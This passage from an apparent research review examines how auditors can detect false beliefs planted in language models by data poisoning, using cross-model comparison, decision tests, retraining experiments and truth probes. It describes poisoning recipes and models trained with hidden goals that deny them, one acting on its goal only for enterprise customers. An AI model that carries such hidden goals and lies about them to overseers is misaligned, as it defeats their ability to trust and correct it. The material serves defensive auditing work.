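A model's answers to related questions all come from the same weights, but another model can have different knowledge. This matters most for errors that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers that kept the same meaning across 15 further attempts. In larger models, these errors were about as common or slightly more common, while errors that varied between attempts were much rarer. Repeated sampling was useless for detecting the consistent errors, as expected from the earlier analysis of confidence.

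Such errors often did not carry over to another model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. To catch these errors, Tan and colleagues show a second model the question and the first model's answer, without asking for its own answer, and a classifier checks the second model's activations for signs of an error.

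Each detector's score is how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a classifier using the model's own activations scored 0.825. A classifier using Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Tan and colleagues recommend a larger second model from a different family. But Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as the 7B model, reached 0.869, so on this test the second model's size mattered much more than its family.

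Other studies find far more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set of results, from 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

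This is consistent with the 9.6%, because the two studies counted different questions. Tan and colleagues counted all the questions that Qwen kept getting wrong, including those that the larger Llama model answered correctly. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the format limited how far the answers could differ. The studies suggest that a second model will often disagree with the first model's error, but that when it is also wrong, it is quite likely to give the same wrong answer.

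Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Models are often used to mark other models' answers, and a marker that shares an error will accept it as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar agreement in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It lists overlapping training data, similar finetuning and similar architecture as possible causes.

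An investigator can try to choose a second model that is less likely to share the first one's errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this by compressing the models' written answers, much as a computer makes a zip file. If C(x) is the compressed size of one model's text, C(y) that of the other's, and C(xy) that of both together, the distance between them is

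NCD = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose each text compresses to 100 kilobytes. If the two together compress to 120, they share many patterns and the distance is 0.2. If they compress to 180, it is 0.8.

Tieman and Markou adjusted this distance for how often each character appeared and compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer beyond what chance and the appeal of each wrong option would produce. On their scale, where 0 means no more agreement than expected, the score fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than expected. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared errors in the same way, so two models that express different opinions do not necessarily make independent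 errors.

A second model helps expose a corrupted belief mainly when it wasn't trained on the same false text. Suppose 1% of a model's answers come from corrupted beliefs, and a second model agrees with 90% of the other answers. If the second model trained on different text and repeats 10% of the corrupted answers, a disagreement raises the chance that an answer is corrupted from 1% to about 8%, and agreement lowers it to about 0.1%. If both models learned from the same false documents and the second repeats 90% of the corrupted answers, the chance stays at 1% whether they agree or disagree.

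The cake model's false belief is easy to expose by comparison with other models, because the false documents went into one finetuning run and almost any other model would output 350°F. A false edit in a Wikipedia snapshot, or a misconception spread across Common Crawl, could enter many developers' training data. That may be one reason a vote by other models removed fewer confident errors than ordinary ones in Xu and colleagues' experiments. For a widespread falsehood, a better check is a model that finished training before the false text appeared, provided that the true fact is old enough for that model to have learned it.

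## Does a correct answer mean the falsehood is gone?

A correct answer from a suspect model, whether at the first attempt or after its developer has retrained it, is not enough reason for an auditor to stop testing. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements, asked about them directly, and then had the same models supply the information for a decision that depended on the fact. Some models that gave the wrong answer still led mostly to correct decisions, and some led to bad decisions despite answering correctly.

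### A guessing game with eight cities

Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight open models on short false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country they targeted. Each model had a matched control trained on the true capitals instead. None of the training text mentioned the game that followed.

In the game, a board shows eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed program then uses the answers to pick a card, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

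The groups of four are arranged so that any two cities differ on exactly four of the seven questions. On one possible board, the correct answers for Paris and Berlin would be:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the capital is Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| If the capital is Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The program picks the card that matches the most answers. If a model answers as if the capital were Paris except on one question, Paris still matches six answers and no other card matches more than four, so the program still picks Paris. Berlin beats Paris outright only if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the model gives each city's answer to two of those four and answers the rest correctly, Paris, Berlin and a third city each match five answers, and the program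 breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer. A partly learned falsehood can therefore lead the program to pick a third city that seems unrelated to it.

For the direct questions, Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of the two capitals as endings to five sentences. The table shows the results, with the control's figure before the poisoned model's.

| Model | Direct questions favouring the false capital | Games picking the false capital | Games picking the true capital |
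|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
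| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The false capital won 95.8–100% of the direct comparisons, but models picked it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Gemma picked the false capital 10 points more often and the correct one 26 points less often, so most of its extra errors were other cities, which a count of false-capital picks would miss.

Most of the gap arises before the program picks a card. The smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital every time on direct questions and 94.5% of the time when choosing among all eight names. When a single yes-or-no question separated the two capitals, it took the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models. It had learned to complete a sentence with "Berlin" much more thoroughly than to judge a list containing Berlin.

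This may be because the training text repeated a few sentence patterns many times. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on varied documents usually did apply plausible false claims in practical tasks, so the small shifts in the game are weak evidence that more varied false text would also have little effect. The amount of false text matters too. With 4,000 false sentences per country, the rise in false picks was larger in all six models tested, at 4.5 to 17.2 points.

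Whether a false fact affects an answer can also depend on whether the model states it first. When asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, one poisoned model correctly gave the Chilean peso. When asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and the euro. Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the answer was the false city's currency or continent 63 times when the model was asked to name the capital first, and once when it was asked for the answer alone. A model can recall Chile's currency without thinking of its capital, so a correct short answer is weak evidence of which capital it would name.

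### When the direct answer is right

The opposite case, in which a model favours the true answer but the falsehood still affects its choices, matters more to an auditor. Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false sentences to 500 per country and tested the two smallest Qwen models on 11 countries in each of three runs. Each model still favoured the true capital in 15 of the 33 cases. The smaller model switched from the true card to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of them came from those 15 cases. For the larger model, it was 12 of 18. Two clean models trained with different random seeds differed in this way on only about three boards at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

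These facts passed narrowly. In the smaller model, the true capital's average log-likelihood lead over the false one fell from 18.4 to 0.15 per token, so it went from about 100 million times as probable to 1.16 times. For the facts that failed, the lead fell nearly as far, from 16.4 to −0.30.

The facts that passed and those that failed also had similar effects on decisions. After allowing for ordinary disagreement between clean models, models switched to the false card on 6.1% of boards for the facts that passed and 6.6% for those that failed, though both figures are very uncertain. A shrunken lead is a good reason to investigate, but it did not reliably predict which countries' decisions would change, so it can't replace testing the decisions.

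Even the direct answer depends on how the auditor asks. In a separate test with a lower dose, a poisoned Llama model gave the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when asked for a city, and for 11 when asked for a sentence. A poisoned Qwen model gave 11 false answers when asked for a city and none when asked for a sentence. For 10 of Llama's 17 false answers, the true capital had scored higher in the comparison of probabilities, so that comparison can also miss a falsehood that the model writes out.

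General benchmarks are even less likely to find the problem. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, the model preferred the false version in all 12 of their location tests. MMLU, a standard benchmark, has 14,042 questions, but only six mention the spleen and two ask where it is. The model got both of those right, and its overall score was 0.2 points below its matched control's.

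### A story that outlasts its number

Real misinformation often combines a false number with a false description. On 6 January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They gave each model 12 prompts about the fires, such as a request for a short news brief. After training on the false posts, 15 of the models' 36 answers claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never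 mentioned arson.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others said police had arrested 13 or 133 people, so an auditor searching for the planted number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts the model learned the story from, the researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

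| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The model learned the arrest story from the wording with either number, and the number spread without the story. An auditor therefore has to check each part of a claim separately. The counts are small and come from one small model and one news story, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three runs.

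A model can also repeat a false number less often while its answers still lead to wrong decisions. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models trained on the false posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. The true figure is 24, so they checked whether each reply wrongly exceeded 50 and 100. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, mostly because the models switched to 133. Wrong outcomes on these checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The posts don't explain all of the increase, because wrong outcomes also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68.

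### Does retraining repair the belief?

Continuing to train a model on text that leaves out a falsehood often fails to remove it. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training on text that avoided the target countries raised the number of answers beginning with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. Zhang and colleagues had also found that planted comparisons persisted through ordinary chat training, although Graf and colleagues' larger models lost most of a planted brand preference.

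Training on the true statements works much better for direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B models poisoned by replacing every true statement about the target capitals with false ones. After 2,048 corrective updates, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But they picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models given the same correction picked the right card in 88.4% of games.

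To separate the effect of the true statements from that of extra training, the researchers gave other copies of both models the same amount of training on text without the target facts, which they call replay. They then calculated

Δ = (poisoned, corrected − poisoned, replay) − (clean, corrected − clean, replay)

where each term is game accuracy. A negative value means that correction cost the poisoned model more than the clean one. In the three runs, Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points.

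This looks more like damage to the models than a surviving false belief. Before correction, the poisoned models picked the right card in 81–94% of games. Afterwards, they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it wasn't. They did badly even when both capitals were in the same group, where believing in the wrong one wouldn't change the answer. Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the cause.

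The result is also narrow, since it comes from three runs of one small model. The other models and subjects tested could not support a comparison because the clean models were too weak at the game before or after correction.

The damage was much milder when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens in a web corpus. Correction brought preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and the poisoned models picked the right card in 82.7% of games, with no consistent difference from clean models. But some trace of the falsehood remained. In the poisoned models, the true capital typically led by about 5 on the log scale, compared with 13 to 17 in corrected clean models. When told to use the false capital, the poisoned models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

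Corrective training has also worked on behaviour. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. After 107 corrective steps, 2.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 14.9% after the same amount of generic training and 2.5% for a clean model. Correct answers to unrelated prompts worked as well as corrections of the poisoned examples. This would help a developer who can't identify the poisoned examples, but it may not work for a false fact such as a wrong oven temperature, because good answers about other subjects don't contain the right one. The corrected models also still scored more than 10 points below the original model on task quality.

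The wording of corrective text also matters. *Negation Neglect* showed that warnings placed around a false story do little to stop a model from believing it, while denials within the sentences themselves work. In a discussion of that work, one of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the most far-fetched claims, the model's belief ended near zero. So corrections may not need to outnumber the false text, at least when the falsehood was already implausible.

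Correcting a corrupted belief could also make a model misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model to give answers that contradict its existing beliefs can have this effect, and argues that a true update looks the same as a false one to a model that believes otherwise. The paper's experiments did not start from corrupted beliefs, however.

Other repairs need something a developer may not have. Churina and colleagues' activation patching requires a clean copy of the model. Retraining from scratch requires clean data, and Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any unidentified poison will enter the new model too.

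### Routine tasks that suppress corrections

A model can also have the right fact and still repeat a user's mistake. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contained a false premise. They tested eight models on the bare requests and on versions framed as ordinary work. When asked about the features of the Tesla Model S at its 2008 launch, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the same request came from someone writing a literature review who wanted formal prose and nothing beyond the outline, the model described the 2008 debut as fact.

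Of the false premises that a model corrected when they stood alone, it let through between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) when they appeared in a work request. These rates are high partly because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each request and counted a failure if the model let the premise through in any of them. In another test, which examined the parts of a request separately and together, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the premise outright in 4% of the requests that combined all the parts, GPT-5.1 in 30% and DeepSeek in 60%. Chen and colleagues queried the commercial models between January and March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

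Small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-5.1 accepted 18% of the premises when the request asked for no extra explanation, and 61% when it said there was no need to verify the basics. Telling a model to check facts helped only a little. With that instruction, Qwen3.5-9B corrected about a fifth of the premises it had previously accepted. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that models told to correct any misinformation in the prompt did so only 48% of the time on questions they could answer correctly.

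These models corrected the false premises when asked about them directly, so their beliefs about the premises were not corrupted. But the results matter for a repaired model, which may answer every direct question correctly and still copy the old falsehood from a user's draft into a finished document.

### What an audit should test

An audit should therefore test the uses of a fact as well as the fact itself. For a model that once held the oven claim, it could include these tests:

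| Test | Example | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions in several formats, with the log-likelihood difference | Ask for a number, a full sentence and a filled blank | The true answer leads only narrowly, or only in one format |
| Decisions that depend on the fact | Have the model choose an oven setting from a list | The answer is right but the choice is wrong |
| Each part of the false account | Ask what high heat does to a sponge, without mentioning 450°F | The number has gone but the explanation remains |
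| A routine task containing the falsehood | Ask for a neatly formatted version of a recipe that says 450°F | The model copies an error it would correct if asked |
| The same decisions about facts nobody altered | Have the model choose settings for bread or roast chicken | The repair has damaged a more general ability |

The auditor should count every wrong decision, including those that don't match the planted falsehood, because most of the damage in Gemma and in the corrected Qwen models consisted of such mismatched errors. A developer can also give a clean copy of the model the same correction and compare the two, which is the only way to tell the effects of the poison from those of the correction. An outside auditor usually has no clean copy and must compare against the unaltered facts instead.

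## Can truth probes on the model's activations find the belief?

Most of the tests so far use only the model's output, but an investigator who has the model's weights can also examine its activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish the activations for true statements from those for false ones. It can then score unlabelled statements.

Activations sometimes contain information that isn't reflected in the model's answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that a probe on the base version of OLMo 2 7B perfectly separated true from false negated statements, scoring 4.54 on a scale where 0 means no separation and 4.54 is the maximum. The model's own answers barely separated them, scoring 0.80, but reached 3.36 after finetuning. A probe could therefore expose a corrupted belief if the activations still marked the claim as false.

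### How to build a truth probe

1. Collect short statements on several topics, such as the locations of cities, and label each one true or false. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 of each.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token, usually in a middle layer. By that token, the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations.
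4. Test the classifier on a topic left out of its training, in case it has learned something specific to cities.
5. Apply it to the suspect statement and to its true counterpart.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p(true) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the list of activations, often several thousand numbers, and w holds one weight for each. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, fitting looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

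−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are often more activations than labelled statements, and without it the classifier could fit accidents of the sample.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. A true statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and sigmoid(3) is about 0.95. A false statement with activations (−1, 0.5) would score −2, and sigmoid(−2) is about 0.12.

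A simpler probe skips the fitting and sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. In both versions, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far a statement's activations lie along it.

Finetuning can rotate the truth direction in a model's activations, so a probe fitted on the original model may give wrong readings on a finetuned one. For example, when Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to be broadly misaligned, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.58 at one layer (1 would mean no rotation). They therefore fitted a new probe to each finetuned model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead applies one frozen probe to every finetuned model and checks how far its readings drift.

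### Where the method came from

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces truth probes to Azaria and Mitchell, who showed in 2023 that a model's activations can predict whether a statement is true. Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without any labels, using the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial should sum to 1.

Their method turns each claim into two statements, one affirming it (x⁺) and one denying it (x⁻). It first subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "yes" or "no". It then looks for a direction that minimises

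(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the loss penalises pairs of probabilities that do not sum to 1. The second penalises the trivial solution of assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The method separates the statements into two groups but cannot determine which group is true, because swapping them leaves the loss unchanged.

The method therefore cannot detect a false belief that is coherent, and neither can the consistency check based on the same rule. A probability of 0.95 for "cakes bake at 450°F" and 0.05 for its denial gives a loss of 0.0025, and swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss.

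In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark gave three kinds of evidence for a truth direction. Plots of the activations showed true and false statements in separate clusters, probes trained on one set of statements worked on others, and altering the activations made a model treat false statements as true and vice versa. The last result matters because a probe can work by finding a pattern that plays no part in the model's answers.

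The reason such a direction exists is less certain. One hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising truth helps a model predict text. The model could do this by comparing the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. If so, a model that has memorised 450°F would find a match in a sentence containing 450°F and a mismatch in one containing 350°F.

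Probes transfer better to some kinds of statements than to others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found clear clusters for simple factual recall, but a probe trained on one complex task scored 0.57 on a harder one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the harder task itself scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and found that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. A probe trained on an unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on the same material, so it tended to rank falsehoods above truths.

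### A sincere falsehood should pass

A truth probe measures what a model treats as true. Suppose false training text moves the model's activations for "cakes bake at 450°F" from (−1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5) in the two-activation example. The probe's score rises from 0.12 to 0.95, even though the probe's weights have not changed and it is working as designed. Adding more general knowledge to the probe's labelled training data would not fix this, because those labels cover subjects other than ovens. The probe could likewise give a low score to a correct statement about a recent change that the model has not learned.

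This limit is easy to miss because probes can be very good at detecting lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They assembled 163,016 conversations and labelled them using well-known facts or evidence in the conversation, such as an answer that contradicts an earlier search result. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" In testing, the researchers often scored a response by the difference between the probe's outputs for the replies "Yes" and "No".

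The probes also detected some lies that a reader could not identify from the conversation. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. The researchers' most complex probe, a small neural network that combines information from several layers and tokens, separated the false denials from the honest ones with a score of 0.995. *Did you lie?* (2026) had supplied seven of the eight hidden-goal models and found probes ineffective on them. The new probes scored above 0.90 on five of the eight. However, the model's tendency to admit lying when asked worked about as well, with a median score of 0.913 against 0.908 for the complex probe.

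The exceptions fit the idea that these probes follow the model's current belief. One model had the goal of steering users towards a fictional cloud provider, but acted on it only when the prompt identified them as enterprise customers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when it told enterprise customers it had no such goal, but only 2% when it told free users the same thing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not believe it has the goal.

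One way Hollinsworth and colleagues establish that a model believes a claim is to show that the model predicts its training text well and could not do so without internalising the claim. If the cake model meets that test, its answer of 450°F is not a knowing falsehood under their definition. An answer of 350°F given to please a user would be one, even though it is correct. They accept this consequence and state that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief.

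Such a probe could still help an investigator sort false answers by cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions. In all but the smallest model, their probes separated false answers from truthful ones with scores of at least 0.98, which suggests that most of the false answers contradicted the models' own knowledge. A false answer that the probe does not flag is harder to classify because it could be a corrupted belief, a guess, or a lie that the probe missed.

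### Standard probes on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues tested whether implanted falsehoods pass a truth probe. For each claim, they fitted a standard probe to the edited Llama 3.3 70B, using activations from layer 35 of 80. The 200 training statements came from DBpedia14, a collection of descriptions sorted into categories. For example, a statement about a Colombian airline assigned it either to the right category, company, or to a wrong one such as artist.

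They then took 40 two-option questions about each implanted claim and completed each question once with the true answer and once with the false one. The implanted belief rate was the share of questions for which the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a high error rate on implanted claims suggests that the model genuinely believes them.

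Truth probes classified most claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. The exceptions were the most egregious claims. Poor transfer is unlikely to explain this result, since Slocum and colleagues checked that the probes worked on other sets of simple statements.

Claims that appeared only in the prompt also passed the probe, even though the models often abandoned them when challenged. Adding a warning to the prompt that the model had been finetuned on something false reduced the probe's support for prompted claims more than for SDF claims. A single reading therefore cannot distinguish a belief stored in the weights from one that depends on the prompt. An investigator should remove any instructions that could supply the claim and take readings both with and without a challenge.

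The format of the statement also affected the readings. When Slocum and colleagues put the claims into ordinary chat exchanges, the probes gave weaker support for the implanted claims. But in that format they also often scored the false version as more likely to be true in the original model, which had never learned the claims. The probes were probably less accurate on chat exchanges, so an auditor should check them on known facts written in the same style as the suspect claim.

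### Probes trained on other implanted claims

A standard probe is trained only on ordinary facts. Slocum and colleagues also built what they call adversarial probes, which are trained on other implanted claims as well. Even if a model treats a falsehood as true in most respects, its activations for that falsehood might differ in some way from its activations for genuine knowledge.

They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the smaller model to save computing time. They also collected 20 facts that they did not train the model on. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Each probe was therefore fitted to labelled examples of other falsehoods that the model had learned in the same way, but not to the claim being tested.

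The 20 implanted true claims were an important control. The researchers had trained the model on them with the same kind of synthetic documents as the false ones, so a probe could not succeed just by separating recently trained claims from older knowledge.

| | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Claims implanted in each model | One false | 20 false and 20 true |
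| Labelled examples | General knowledge | General knowledge and other implanted claims |
| Layer | 35 | 15 |
| Result for SDF claims | Most passed as true, except egregious ones | Most failed, except the most plausible ones |

The adversarial probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. If the 20 false claims were divided equally among the four classes of plausibility, the probes missed eight in total.

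The claims that the probes missed include invented political events, which are also hard to expose by questioning. This is unsurprising, because the model had little or no contrary knowledge for a probe to detect. But Slocum and colleagues searched only for a single direction in the activations, and a more complex classifier might do better.

An auditor would also have trouble obtaining the labelled examples. A developer that had found some of an attacker's falsehoods could use them to train a probe for the rest. An auditor who had found none could implant invented claims in a copy of the suspect model and train the probe on those. None of these experiments tested whether such a probe would recognise a falsehood learned from ordinary web pages, which may leave a different trace in the activations or no trace at all.

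### Does the probe detect falsity or writing style?

Even if a probe separates implanted falsehoods from true statements, the model may still believe the falsehoods. The synthetic documents used to implant them have their own style, and the probe could be detecting that style's effect on the activations.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by leaving the implanted true claims out of the probe's training examples, so that the probe could use any sign of synthetic training as well as any sign of falsity. It caught more of the five false claims about events before the cutoff, but two of them still largely passed as true, as did every claim about an event after the cutoff. SDF therefore leaves a trace unrelated to truth, although that trace was not enough to expose the most plausible claims.

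The researchers also examined which concepts an adversarial probe relied on. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, some of which a person can interpret by looking at the text that activates them. They compared the probe's direction with each feature and inspected the 20 that matched most strongly. Some had an obvious connection with truth:

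- One feature responded to false claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada. It lowered the probe's truth score.
- Another responded to conspiracy theories and other widely discussed but unsupported claims. It also lowered the score.
- Hypothetical questions activated a third, such as how much helium would lift an elephant. This feature lowered the score too, so the model may represent some implanted claims partly as "what if" scenarios.

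Other features, which responded to things being normal or conventional, raised the score. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text, typically to present the claim as unexpected but true. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this pattern. The implanted true claims may not fully control for it, since there is less reason to describe a familiar truth as surprising.

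These results probably overstate how well an adversarial probe would work outside the laboratory. Someone who repeats a common misconception usually presents it as ordinary knowledge, and an attacker could instruct a language model to avoid expressing surprise. The probe would then have to rely only on signs that the statement is false.

Familiarity can also mislead a probe in the other direction. After Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned Llama to play historical figures, the probe gave those figures' false beliefs an average score of 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), compared with 0.86 for facts already accepted in their time. Finetuning had added only 0.05, so the false beliefs must already have scored about 0.38 in the original model. A false idea that was once widely believed can therefore get a middling score even in a model that correctly rejects it.

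### Counting words for "false" in the activations

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief without training a truth classifier. They used the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic developed as a refinement of the logit lens. It converts a layer's activations into the form that the model's output step normally receives before feeding them in:

word scores at layer l = output step(J_l h_l)

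Here h_l is the layer's activations, and J_l is a fitted matrix that estimates how a change in them would affect the final layer. The result ranks the words the activations point to, whether or not the model writes them.

Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to Qwen3-8B on 24 general reasoning texts. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens came from a list of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list had 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, because the model's activations often pointed to Chinese words. In the test below, each claim was in the prompt. They took the count just after the model had processed the claim, before it began to answer, and averaged it over layers 16 to 28.

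| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF, trained on one false claim | False, from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| SDF, trained on one false claim | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |

The lens responded clearly when the model rejected a claim. The count for the claim SDF implanted was as low as for a true statement in the original model. The lens therefore has the same limit as a standard truth probe, even though it uses no truth labels.

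The SDF models also had a lower count than the original model for false claims they were not trained on. Training on one falsehood may have made them less sceptical in general, which would fit their reduced ability to tell real things from invented ones.

A low count doesn't always mean that a model believes a statement. Sutradhar and Roger placed obviously false statements in the prompts of models trained to accept claims inside a special tag. Even outside the tag, where the models had no such training, the count was between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 1.74 in the original model. The finetuning had reduced the signal for false statements more broadly. Fitting a new lens to each model gave similar results, so a poorly fitting lens was not the cause.

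The count separated believing models from a disbelieving one, but it was also an unreliable guide to how firmly a model held a particular belief. The original model, which had the highest counts, kept asserting a false claim through two objections in only 0.6% of conversations. Two models trained to accept claims from the prompt had low counts and did so in 47% and 55% of conversations. Within the first of these, the count had almost no correlation with whether the model kept asserting a claim (0.03). The second had also been rewarded for not citing the prompt, and it was less likely to keep asserting claims with higher counts (a correlation of −0.37).

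### When false training blurs the truth signal

A truth probe that cannot flag the implanted claim might still detect damage to how the model represents unrelated statements. An independent researcher finetuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of false documents from an earlier study of SDF. The researcher then used a mean-difference probe to score 40 simple statements unrelated to the false claims, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table gives the average score for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

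| Finetuning text | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False: cakes bake at 450°F | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False: a second Makemake, a new dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False: arithmetic varies from place to place | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Airline customer-service dialogues | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant answers | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Worked mathematics problems | Not tested | 0.75 |

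Finetuning on any of the three false sets narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements in both models. Fitting a new probe afterward did not restore the gap, so true and false statements had become harder to separate with a single direction. In the smaller model, the gap narrowed mainly because the scores of false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18, while those of true statements hardly changed. In the larger model, it narrowed because the scores of true statements fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.70, while those of false statements stayed near zero.

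Training on the mathematics problems narrowed the gap in the larger model by 0.13, close to the average of 0.15 for the false documents. Any large change in the type of training text may have this effect, so a narrower gap would not show a developer that the text was false.

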